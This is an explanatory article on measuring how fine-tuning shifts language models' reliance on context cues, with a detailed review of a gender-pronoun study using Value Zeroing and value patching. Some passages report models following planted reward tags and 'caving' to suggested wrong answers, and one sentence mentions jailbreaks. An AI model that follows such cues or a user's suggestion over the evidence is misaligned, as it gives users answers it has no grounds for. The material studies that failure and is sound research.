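# How fine-tuning changes which context cues a language model relies on

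## What it means for a language model to rely on a cue

A language model estimates how probable each word is at a given place in a text. The text often contains more evidence than the estimate needs. For example, one Wikipedia biography begins "Ron Masak is an American actor" and continues "He began as a stage performer, and much of his work is in theater." If the word "his" were hidden, a reader could infer it from "Ron", "actor" or "He" alone. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, count the surname as a fourth cue, though they concede that it indicates gender only if the model has memorised the person.

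A model can correctly predict "his" from any of those words, so its accuracy doesn't show which of them it used. Fine-tuning, which trains a general model further for a particular job, can change which words the model relies on without changing its predictions. This is harmless in the Masak biography because every cue points to the truth. It becomes a problem when a cue matches the answer only by an accident of the training data, as when a model trained to grade essays comes to rely on their length.

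A context cue, or cue, is a part of the input (such as a word, a position or an annotation) that carries, or seems to carry, information about the answer.

### How a transformer combines words

BERT and GPT-2, the two models in the biography experiments, are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a second step transforms each vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the vector at each position as a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The model then converts the final vector at the blank into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

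Attention is where a word such as "He" can affect the blank. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side (the standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads). For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query at the blank with the key of each token, which yields attention weights that add up to one, and then sums the value vectors in those proportions:

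y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here x_j is the vector of token j, f(x_j) is its value vector after one more linear step, q_i and k_j are the query and the key, d is their dimension, and α_ij is the attention weight. The weight determines how much "He" contributes to the head's output, and the value vector determines the content of that contribution. Amirzadeh and colleagues intervene on value vectors because this lets them change what a cue supplies without changing the attention pattern.

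BERT is an encoder model. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, it learned to restore hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Amirzadeh and colleagues tested it on the Masak biography by replacing "his" with a mask token and keeping the words after it, "work is in theater". GPT-2, a decoder model, learned to predict the next token from only the preceding ones, so its input stops at "much of".

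### How fine-tuning changes a model

Pretraining produces the base model. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights, the numbers that pretraining set, and fine-tuning methods differ in the signal they use.

Supervised fine-tuning pairs each input with the desired output and raises the probability of that output. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, use multiple-choice questions as inputs and the letter of the correct option as the output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected output for each input. It widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and a parameter β controls how strongly DPO keeps the trained model close to that copy. For their DPO runs, Jia and Wu pair the correct letter with a randomly drawn wrong one. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model generates its own answers,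 a program checks them (for example, by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests), and training makes the rewarded answers more probable.

These signals all score the output, but in their ordinary form they don't indicate which part of the input the output should depend on.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights change, and it works with any of these signals. It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained pair is called an adapter. Removing it restores the base model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the base and fine-tuned models.

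### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

A model's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when an experimenter alters the cue and keeps the rest of the input fixed. For example, an experimenter could change "He" to "She" in the Masak text and leave "Ron Masak is an American actor" as it is. The more the probability of "his" then drops, the more the model relies on that pronoun in that text. A reliance shift is the change in a model's reliance on a cue from before to after fine-tuning, measured on the same items and in the same prompt format.

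When altering a cue, it is easy to miss a copy of it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from retrieved passages or from memory by replacing a value in the passages with a false one and asking again. Their first version of the test changed the body of each passage but not the title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 was counted as answering from memory even though it could have read the year in the title. In 31% to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory, the old value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

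People often report several other quantities as if they were reliance. One is the presence of information inside the model, which researchers look for with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the model's internal vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says a main limitation of the method is that a successful probe does not show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT by removing the directions in the vectors from which a linear probe could read a property. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech reduced it from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing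 the same number of random directions reduced it to 56.5%.

The result for phrases calls for some caution, because removing the phrase information slightly lowered accuracy (from 57.7% to 56.9%) when the target word was masked, as in the biography test. Elazar and colleagues also think that earlier layers may already have used the information.

Attention weight is also a poor substitute for a measure of reliance, because a large weight on a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in BERT for the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The token's attention weights are large but its transformed vectors are small, and the two are negatively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.69), so little information flows from it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*,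 had already found that attention weights agree poorly with the effect of leaving a word out, and that very different weights could give nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed the conclusion; according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), these alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Attention weights therefore still have some value as a hint about reliance, though they don't measure it.

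Cue reliability, written p, is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct answer. It is a property of the dataset, so anyone can compute it before training a model. Models trained on data with the same p can still rely on the cue to different degrees. Jia and Wu trained three models on data with a p of 0.95, and one of them followed the cue less often than the other two.

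### Redundant, spurious and misleading cues

Redundant cues are several cues in one input, each sufficient for the correct answer. "Ron", "actor" and "He" are redundant in the Masak text.

A spurious cue predicts the answer in the training data but is not evidence for it, so the cue and the answer may not match when the model is used. In one of Jia and Wu's training inputs, the question is 2+2 and the options are 3, 4 and 5. The 4 is tagged "(Reward: 5)" and the other options are tagged "(Reward: 0)". Every label is correct, and a model that adds gives the same answers throughout training as a model that picks the option with the highest reward tag. The tags are therefore redundant with the arithmetic as well as spurious.

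A misleading cue is one that an experimenter has placed so that it points to a wrong answer. Moving "(Reward: 5)" from the 4 to the 3 makes the tag misleading and distinguishes the two models, without changing the question, the options or the correct answer.

The effect of a cue's position also needs to be separated from the effect of the word used. In the biographies, the first cue is a first name and the later ones are mostly nouns and pronouns, so a model that seems to rely more on the first cue may be relying more on names. Amirzadeh and colleagues checked this by deleting the surname and replacing the first name with "he" or "she". The pattern across positions held, which suggests that position mattered more than the word used.

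### When two cues back each other up

Any definition based on changing one thing at a time can miss redundant causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing only one rock doesn't stop the bottle from breaking, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause.

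Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, run into the same problem. They score each piece of context by how much information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. Two exact duplicates therefore score zero each, which they regard as a merit because repeating an instruction should not make it look more important. But in their example of two people giving the same directions to a café, they credit only the first speaker, which the formula cannot do. The formula measures unique contribution, so both copies of a duplicated instruction would score zero even if the model depended wholly on that instruction.

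Suppose that "actor" and "He" are the only cues a model uses to choose between "his" and "her", and that each adds 4 to the log-odds of "his". If fine-tuning changes the contributions to 1 for "actor" and 7 for "He", they still add up to 8, so the log-odds of "his" are the same as before even though the model's reliance on each cue has changed.

| Cues left in the text | Probability of "his" before | Probability of "his" after |
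|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| "He" only | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| "actor" only | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Fine-tuning leaves the probability on the intact text unchanged. Before fine-tuning, adding one cue to a text with no cues raises the probability by 0.48, but removing either cue from the intact text lowers it by less than 0.02. Someone who only tested removal could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither cue. Mueller recommends both removing causes where they are present and adding them where they are absent, and intervening on several causes together where possible. Replacing a cue with its opposite also helps. Abbas and colleagues point out that deleting a passage removes support for every candidate answer at once, whereas editing it forces a choice between two.

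The definition still holds, but how much a model relies on a cue depends on what else the input contains. A model can rely very little on "He" when "actor" is also present, and a great deal on "He" when it is the only cue. It is less clear how often one cue makes another completely redundant. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict redundancy among the components of a large language model, and that their effects usually add up, so each has some effect on the output. This is a reason to record probabilities as well as the chosen word, since a small effect may change only the probabilities.

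### When good evidence turns spurious

Amirzadeh and colleagues list "actor" as a male cue and "actress" as a female one, which is reasonable for biographies that use "actor" only for men. Many publications now use "actor" for women as well. If a model fine-tuned on the first kind of text were used on the second, "actor" would become a spurious cue without any change in the model, which would rely on the word as much as before even though it was no longer evidence of gender.

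Some cues are harder to classify because the answer depends on them only in combination with other words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies cues by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the word were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example that lacks it would produce the label. Spielberg's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for recognizing that the sentence contradicts an earlier one about compounding, but it is not sufficient, because "not" alone does not make a contradiction. A word's classification can also vary from sentence to sentence. "Titanic" is irrelevant in most reviews, but not in one that puts a film on the same level as Titanic.

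Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, and admit that this may make every word spurious. Under the narrower definition used above, a cue is spurious only if it is not evidence at all, so the word "not" doesn't qualify, and the mistake is treating it as sufficient. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes a related case, a predictor that works only because negation is rare in its data.

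The distinction affects what a test can prove. If changing a director's name changes the predicted sentiment, the model is relying on a cue it should ignore. If changing "not" changes the prediction, the new prediction may be correct, so the experimenter has to keep the cue and vary the words around it, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tried this with word overlap, a cue that can lead models to predict that one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs with high overlap where the second did not follow, BERT was right 12.9% of the time in one test set and 82.5% in another. The first set also required BERT to parse constructions, such as the passive, that were rare in the training data, so its low score there reflects both reliance on overlap and failure to parse the sentences.

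## How reliance is measured before and after fine-tuning

Researchers determine how much a model's reliance on a cue has shifted by comparing measurements from before and after fine-tuning. Any other difference between the two measurements, such as in the test items or prompt format, can be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

Experimenters can measure reliance internally, by changing a vector inside the network and recording the effect on another vector or on the output, or behaviourally, by changing the prompt and recording the answer. The behavioural method works even without access to the model's internals.

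### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced Value Zeroing to measure how much one token contributes to another token's representation within a single layer. To find out how much "He" contributes to the hidden pronoun in the Masak biography, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the text through BERT and record x̃_i, the vector for the blank at the end of the layer.
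2. Run the layer again on the same inputs, but set the value vector of "He" to zero in every attention head. This gives a second vector for the blank, x̃_i^¬j.
3. Take the cosine distance between the two vectors, C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i, x̃_i^¬j). It is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
4. Repeat this for the other tokens and divide each distance by the sum of all the distances, so that the scores add up to one.

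Value Zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. Deleting the word would change them. Suppose the attention weights at the blank are 0.5 for "He", 0.3 for "actor" and 0.2 for everything else. Deleting "He" would raise the weight of "actor" to 0.6, because the weights must add up to one, while Value Zeroing keeps it at 0.3. With deletion, the change at the blank would therefore mix the loss of "He" with the extra weight on "actor".

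Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do", and only "pictures" shows that the missing verb is plural. BERT was right on 96% of such items before fine-tuning and 99% after, so they expected a good measure to point to the cue word. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue word a larger share than competing methods did. A method that covered only the attention half of each layer made BERT look unable to use the cue words. Value Zeroing avoids this problem because it compares vectors at the end of the full layer.

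That test doesn't carry over completely to redundant cues, since nobody knows in advance which of several sufficient words a model uses.

### Value patching

A cue can change the vector at the blank without affecting the prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore added a second measure, value patching, to test how much a cue affects the prediction.

They first write an altered text in which every cue has the opposite gender: "Amy Willinsky is an American actress. She began as a stage performer". The replacement names split into as many tokens as the originals, so that every position lines up. They run the altered text and save its value vectors. Then they run the original text and record p_t, the probability of the correct pronoun, "his". Finally they run the original text again with one token's value vector, in one layer, replaced by the saved vector from the altered text. If p_t^¬j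 is the new probability of "his", the score is

p_t − p_t^¬j

A fall from 0.90 to 0.65 gives a score of 0.25. Every token gets a score at every layer. Unlike the Value Zeroing scores, these don't have to add up to one.

The score is narrower than reliance as defined earlier because value patching holds the patched layer's attention weights fixed, while changing "He" to "She" in the text could also change which words the model attends to.

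Patching can also overstate how much a single word matters. After the first layer, the vector at "He" contains information that attention has brought in from other tokens, possibly including "Ron" and "actor". The altered text changes all of these at once, so the saved vector at "He" may carry opposite-gender information from several cues. In GPT-2, information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last cue can include information from all the others. A high score there shows that the position matters to the prediction, but earlier words may account for part of the score. Changing only "He" in the text and running the whole model again would separate the effect of "He" from that of the earlier words.

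### Why attention gave no clear pattern

Amirzadeh and colleagues also tried raw attention weights and attention rollout on the biographies. Both methods gave a pattern across the cues that they describe as random, while Value Zeroing gave a clear order.

Raw attention leaves out the value vectors. On the agreement sentences, Mohebbi and colleagues found that it did worse than random scores at picking out the cue word. In the biographies, a measure that multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector agreed with Value Zeroing on BERT, which suggests that the missing value vectors were a large part of the problem with raw attention. Amirzadeh and colleagues had no version of this measure for GPT-2.

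Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addresses a different weakness. Above the first layer, each position already contains a mixture of words, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word that started there. Rollout traces the weights back to the input by multiplying matrices through the layers:

A_l = ½W_l + ½I, and R = A_L ⋯ A_2 A_1

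W_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I represents what each position carries forward unchanged. R_ij is the total weight of all paths from input token j to position i. If the blank gives "He" a weight of 0.4 in layer 2, and "He" gives "actor" a weight of 0.5 in layer 1, both weights are halved and that path adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the score of "actor".

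Rollout worked well in Abnar and Zuidema's main test, on a six-layer encoder that they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with an unknown-word symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the top layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a model fine-tuned for sentiment, however, rollout's rank correlation with a different, gradient-based importance measure was at most 0.13.

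One reason for caution is the equal split between attention and what a position carries forward. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found that the share from other tokens is considerably below one half. The error compounds with depth. If the true share were 20% in every layer, about 7% of a token's weight would stay on its own direct path through 12 layers. With an even split, about 0.02% would stay there, not counting the attention a token gives to itself.

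A decoder's causal mask lets every position attend to the first tokens but few attend to the last, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this biases rollout towards the start of the text unless the experimenter corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023), which adapted rollout to models that generate text, reports large artefacts at the last two image positions, which the causal mask may also have caused. Rollout also does not use the model's output, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact changes in the hidden vectors.

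Attention can follow the answer instead of causing it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied heads that attend to the letter of a suggested option, as in "I think the answer is B." On prompts without any suggestion, the same heads' strongest attention fell on that letter in 22% to 47% of the items that the model answered with it, but in only 4% of the items it answered correctly. If fine-tuning makes a model choose B more often, attention to "B" may rise for that reason alone.

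### Separating a word from its position

A cue near the end of a text may score highly because of its position. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) separate the effect of position from that of the words themselves by moving a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that the same words pass through all ten positions.

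Layer conductance scores each position by gradually changing an all-zero input into the real one. At each step, it multiplies the sensitivity of the predicted token's score to a hidden vector by the change in that vector. It then adds up the products across steps. Averaging these scores over words shows how much each position matters in each layer.

In four decoder models, including GPT-2, the profiles of natural texts and of a text with its words shuffled correlated above 0.99. In the final layer, almost all the importance fell on the word just before the prediction. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that conductance is an approximation, and they did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. Still, their result affects how to read a cue's score, because Amirzadeh and colleagues compare each cue with the average of all the non-cue tokens. In a decoder, it would be fairer to compare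 the last cue with ordinary words at the same distance from the blank.

### Measuring the answer

Behavioural tests usually take a question with several options and add a misleading cue that points to a wrong option, X. Researchers then report some of these measures:

- **Cue-free accuracy** is the share of all items that the model answers correctly without the cue.
- **Cue-follow rate** is the share of items on which the model chooses X with the cue present.
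- **Flip rate** is the share of switches to X among the items that the model answers correctly without the cue. Gupta and colleagues call this caving.
- **Susceptibility** is the rise in the probability of X when the experimenter adds the cue. It also registers shifts too small to change the answer.

Measures of reliance can differ considerably for the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the cue, chooses X (the wrong answer the cue suggests) on 15, and chooses another wrong answer on 25. With the cue, 24 of the 60 correct answers and 6 of the 25 other wrong answers change to X, and the 15 that were already X stay the same.

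| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-free accuracy | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Cue-follow rate | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Flip rate | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Flips as a share of all items | 24 of 100 | 24% |

The cue-follow rate includes 15 questions on which the model would have chosen X anyway.

The same thing happens with real results. Jia and Wu used 294 questions to test a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reward tags. When the tag was on a wrong option, that option scored highest every time. They report a "paired flip" rate of 79.3%, because the correct option had scored highest without the tag on only 233 of the 294 questions. Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, the flip rate would be 233 out of 233, or 100%.

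The same term can refer to different calculations. In some experiments, Gupta and colleagues use "caving" to mean the share of all cued prompts that a model answers with X. By that measure, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved on 23% of 383 items in chat format, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Without the cue, it had answered only 11 of the items correctly, and it flipped on none of those 11 when the cue was added.

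Measured reliance also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. On math questions, Jia and Wu calculate the cue-follow rate only over outputs from which their program could extract an answer. In their main results, the program could read every output from the fine-tuned models but only 36% to 47% of those from the base models. A before-and-after comparison with this denominator would therefore exclude more than half of the base models' outputs and none of the fine-tuned models' outputs.

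A cue-follow rate from one paper and a flip rate from another don't show which model relies more on its cue. Comparing the models requires each model's answers to every item with and without the cue, so that both rates can be calculated for each model. Even then, the papers may differ in the number of answer options and the wording of the cue.

### When a share rises and the effect falls

Normalising Value Zeroing scores creates a similar problem, because each cue's share depends on the effects of all the other tokens. The following example uses invented distances and a text in which only two tokens matter.

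| | Distance for first cue | Distance for last cue | Last cue's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.06 | 75% |

After fine-tuning, zeroing the last cue changes the target's vector by 40% less than before. That cue's share rose only because the first cue's effect fell by 80%. Someone who saw only the shares would probably conclude, wrongly, that fine-tuning had made the model rely more on the last cue.

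Amirzadeh and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning using normalised Value Zeroing scores. These scores show how the balance between cues changed, but not whether the last cue's absolute effect grew. Reporting the raw distances as well would help, but fine-tuning can change how the output depends on a vector, so a distance of 0.06 in one checkpoint might affect the prediction more than 0.10 in another.

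Value patching avoids that difficulty by measuring the output, but the same effect on the log-odds changes a probability less when it starts near 1. Suppose that patching a cue always lowers the log-odds of "his" by 2. If the base model starts at a probability of 0.80, it drops to 0.35, a score of 0.45. If the fine-tuned model starts at 0.99, it drops to 0.93, a score of 0.06, which is more than seven times smaller. Since fine-tuning often makes a model more confident, it makes sense to report the change in log-odds alongside the change in probability.

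### Keeping the two checkpoints comparable

Amirzadeh and colleagues measure reliance only on texts for which the model predicts the right pronoun. Fine-tuning raised GPT-2's accuracy from 66.7% to 77.9% on a test set of 1,435 texts. They don't state whether they filtered the texts separately for each checkpoint. If they did, the average after fine-tuning includes at least 160 texts that the earlier average left out, and these may be harder. Gupta and colleagues compare two models only on items that both answer correctly without the cue.

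Matching reduced some comparisons to between 31 and 51 items, and it favours questions that even the weaker model can answer. Selecting items by one model's behaviour is also risky. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Gemma model on questions chosen because it had flipped on them. Its flip rate started at 100%, so no intervention could raise it. For other tests, they chose the items before running any model.

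Base models have usually had little training on the markers that separate user and assistant turns, so they may answer few questions correctly in chat format. That leaves few correct answers for a cue to change. Gupta and colleagues found that giving both the base and fine-tuned models plain text can reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Both models should therefore receive the same prompt, in a format that both can handle.

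It also helps to check that the prompts with and without the cue really differ. Gupta and colleagues had to exclude 24% of their suggested-answer items from their rates because the software that loaded the data had removed the cue.

Researchers often compare the scores that the model gives to the option letters at the point where its answer would begin, without generating any text. This method sometimes picks the same letter for every question. When Jia and Wu used it on Qwen3-8B without an adapter, option A scored highest on all 300 questions, wherever they put the cue. The marked wrong option was A on 52 of them, so the model appeared to follow the cue 17.3% of the time, but that figure reflects only how often they had marked A.

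A model's preference for option A can look like reliance on a cue that marks A. Testing without a cue exposes this problem, as does excluding questions where the cue marks A. Jia and Wu did both for a model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Without a cue, the model ranked A first on 221 to 229 of 300 questions, depending on the training run. On questions where the cue marked a different option, the model still followed the cue 52% to 58% of the time, so most of the cue's apparent effect was real.

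Generated answers provide another check. A version of Qwen3 fine-tuned only on general instructions also came out at 17.3% by letter scores, but it followed the cue in 59.7% of its written answers. This check can fail too, as it did for the DPO models, which used up their eight-token limit on introductory reasoning before reaching an answer.

The error may also be larger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. Gupta and colleagues found that letter scores matched generated answers on 94% to 100% of prompts for five instruction-tuned models, but on only 60% to 93% for base models in plain text.

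Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce different reliance because the random seed affects training. Jia and Wu tested models on questions where the tag on a wrong option contained the word "Cost". Across three to five runs, the cue-follow rate averaged 26.4% for Qwen3, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and 67.9% for Llama, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points. Reducing the uncertainty for Llama would require more training runs rather than more test questions on a single run.

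### Cues that cover for each other

Redundant cues can hide a shift in reliance even when everything else matches. In the earlier example, "actor" and "He" each added 4 to the log-odds of "his" before fine-tuning. Afterward, "actor" added 1 and "He" added 7, so the total was unchanged and the prediction on the intact text stayed the same.

The result is much clearer when the cues conflict. If an experimenter changes "He" to "She" and leaves "actor" alone, the two cues cancel out before fine-tuning and the probability of "his" is 0.50. After fine-tuning, the pronoun outweighs "actor", so the log-odds are 1 − 7 = −6 and the probability is 0.002.

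Value patching also makes one cue conflict with the others, but only in one layer at a time, so the token's value vectors in the other layers can still supply the original gender. Patching the token in several layers at once would reduce this problem, and patching several cues together would show how much they contribute jointly.

Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy among attention heads. In four of five models, replacing the output of the single most important head with its average output lowered the flip rate by at most one percentage point more than doing the same to a random head. But when they replaced the outputs of eight heads at once, using outputs from the prompt without the cue, they reversed 69% to 92% of the flips in three models. The two tests differ in the type of replacement as well as the number of heads, so redundancy may not explain the whole difference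 in results.

Because joint patching disturbs more of the network, it needs a control. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the flips, so disturbance alone did not cause the large effect.

### Comparing the layers of two models directly

The methods so far measure each checkpoint separately and then subtract. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, instead run the two models together. At each layer, they feed the fine-tuned model's current hidden vectors into that layer and into the same layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, P_l, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component, F_l. They sum each component over the layers at the last token and compare the lengths of the two sums:

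TuCo = ‖Σ F_l‖ / (‖Σ P_l‖ + ‖Σ F_l‖)

Both layers receive the same input, so F_l contains only what fine-tuning changed in that layer. Nuti and colleagues look at all the layers because fine-tuning can alter hidden vectors in ways that don't visibly change the next token but may still affect later ones.

The ratio was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat-like prompts. It also fell in seven open models when the prompt contained a jailbreak, an attack meant to get a harmful answer the model would normally refuse to give. Scaling the fine-tuning component up or down changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the component affects the output.

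However, TuCo gives one number for a whole prompt and doesn't divide it among the cues. A model that learned to use "He" instead of "actor" could have the same TuCo as one that learned a new writing style. An experimenter could calculate TuCo for two texts that differ in a single cue, but fine-tuning can shift a model's reliance from one cue to another while the size of fine-tuning's contribution stays the same. To find out which cue the model came to rely on more, the experimenter would still have to change the cues and measure the output of the model before and after fine-tuning.

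## Gender agreement experiments on the first and last cue

In their biography study, presented at a 2024 workshop on interpreting neural networks, Amirzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-2 relied mostly on later gender cues, and that fine-tuning gave the last cue more weight. BERT relied more on early cues, drawing on the first two before fine-tuning and mainly on the first afterwards.

### The biographies and the training

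The texts come from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. A program marked words as cues if they were on a list of gendered pronouns, titles and nouns, such as "she", "mister", "actress" and "father". The first name and surname count as the first two cues in every text, so a text with two cues has no listed word except the pronoun the model has to predict.

The list includes family words, which often describe someone other than the biography's subject. A man's biography may mention his wife, and Amirzadeh and colleagues don't explain whether "wife" would then count as a cue. Their premise that every cue indicates the right pronoun is therefore only approximately true.

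They sorted the texts into five groups by number of cues, from two to six. Texts with two cues were much more common (2,480 for training and 1,677 for testing) than texts with six (505 and 287), so they cut every group to the size of the smallest. That left 2,525 training texts and 1,435 test texts. The target was always the last pronoun.

For fine-tuning, they used a loss that covers only the model's scores for male and female pronouns. If z_v is the score for word v and the right answer is "his", the loss on one text is

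L = −log( exp(z_his) / Σ_v exp(z_v) ), where v runs over the pronouns

This loss falls when "his" becomes more likely relative to "her" and the other pronouns. Any cue that helps with this is equally useful, so the formula favours neither the first cue nor the last.

Accuracy on the test texts rose from 86.6% to 97.8% for BERT and from 66.7% to 77.9% for GPT-2. Amirzadeh and colleagues say GPT-2 scored lower mainly because it uses only the words before the target. They don't report what share of the biographies are about men, so it is unclear how much better 66.7% is than the accuracy of always predicting a male pronoun.

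### What each model relied on

Value Zeroing, which gives each token a share of the contribution to the target's vector, showed opposite patterns in the two models. In BERT, the early cues contributed most from the middle layers onward. Base BERT drew on both the first name and the surname, while fine-tuned BERT drew mostly on the first name. In GPT-2, the later cues contributed most from the early layers onward, peaking near the final layer, and the first cue contributed least. Fine-tuning strengthened GPT-2's pattern.

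Value patching replaces a cue's value vector with one from the opposite-gender text and measures how much the probability of the right pronoun drops. The results largely agreed with the other results. In fine-tuned BERT, the probability dropped most when the first cue changed, and in GPT-2, when a later cue changed.

GPT-2 was an exception on texts with only two cues, where patching the first name had a larger effect than patching the surname. Amirzadeh and colleagues think this is reasonable because a surname usually reveals little about gender. The exception suggests that GPT-2's preference for late cues doesn't hold when only the early cue carries information about gender.

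They also plot results for a single text, a biography of the singer Leibu Levin. It has four cues (his two names and two uses of "his"), and the missing pronoun follows "during his last years,". Fine-tuned BERT relied mainly on the first name, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the second "his", four tokens before the prediction. GPT-2 also drew on the first name in this text. They take this as a sign of how much individual texts vary.

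### How large the shift was

Amirzadeh and colleagues describe and plot the shift, but they don't report an effect size or test whether the shift is significant. Their plots print individual Value Zeroing scores, and the table gives the highest score on each plot before and after fine-tuning. Based on their description, the highest GPT-2 scores probably belong to the last cue in texts with three or more cues, and most of the highest scores for fine-tuned BERT probably belong to the first cue.

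| Cues in the original text | GPT-2 | GPT-2, names replaced | BERT | BERT, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 → 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.38 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.33 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.20 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.28 |

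On the original texts with three to six cues, GPT-2's peak rose by 53–62%. BERT's peak more than doubled with two cues but barely changed with six, so the narrowing is harder to see in the longer texts.

The value patching scores give some indication that the effect on GPT-2's output also grew, which a larger share alone doesn't prove. With three cues, the scale of the plots ends near 0.03 for the base model and near 0.06 for the fine-tuned one. The end of the scale rises from about 0.02 to 0.04 with four cues and from 0.02 to 0.03 with five, but stays at about 0.015 with six. This is weak evidence, because the end of a scale only roughly indicates the largest score, and because the same patch can take more probability from "his" if fine-tuning has raised the starting probability from a low level.

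The patching effects are small in absolute terms. In texts with six cues, changing one cue in one layer lowered the probability of the right pronoun by at most roughly 1.5 percentage points in GPT-2 and 0.6 points in fine-tuned BERT. Small effects are expected because the five other cues, and the same cue in the eleven other layers, still supply the original gender. In base BERT, the scores for texts with three or more cues fell on both sides of zero, so giving a cue the opposite gender sometimes made the right pronoun more likely. The claim that fine-tuning narrowed BERT's reliance therefore depends mainly on the Value Zeroing results.

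The appendix also has mistakes. Its Value Zeroing plot for fine-tuned BERT with four cues has the same numbers as the plot for another measure, and these differ from the numbers in the main text, which the table uses. Several attention rollout plots for GPT-2 repeat the raw attention scores. The table's figures for three and five cues, and for the replaced names, appear only in the appendix, so they deserve a little less confidence.

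### Whether different texts could explain it

Amirzadeh and colleagues may have averaged over different texts before and after fine-tuning. If so, GPT-2's shift could be partly due to the texts that only the fine-tuned model gets right.

If the fine-tuned model still got every text right that the base model had, and accuracy rose equally in all five groups, about 14% of the texts in its average would be new. With three cues, even if the last cue had the maximum score of 1 in every new text and the other texts stayed at 0.34, the average would reach only about 0.44, but the plot shows 0.54. With six cues, the new texts would have to average about 0.69 to explain the rise from 0.13 to 0.21.

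A change of texts alone therefore probably did not produce the shift, though it may have contributed. Accuracy may also have risen much more in some groups than in others. Using matched texts would rule out differences between the texts as a cause.

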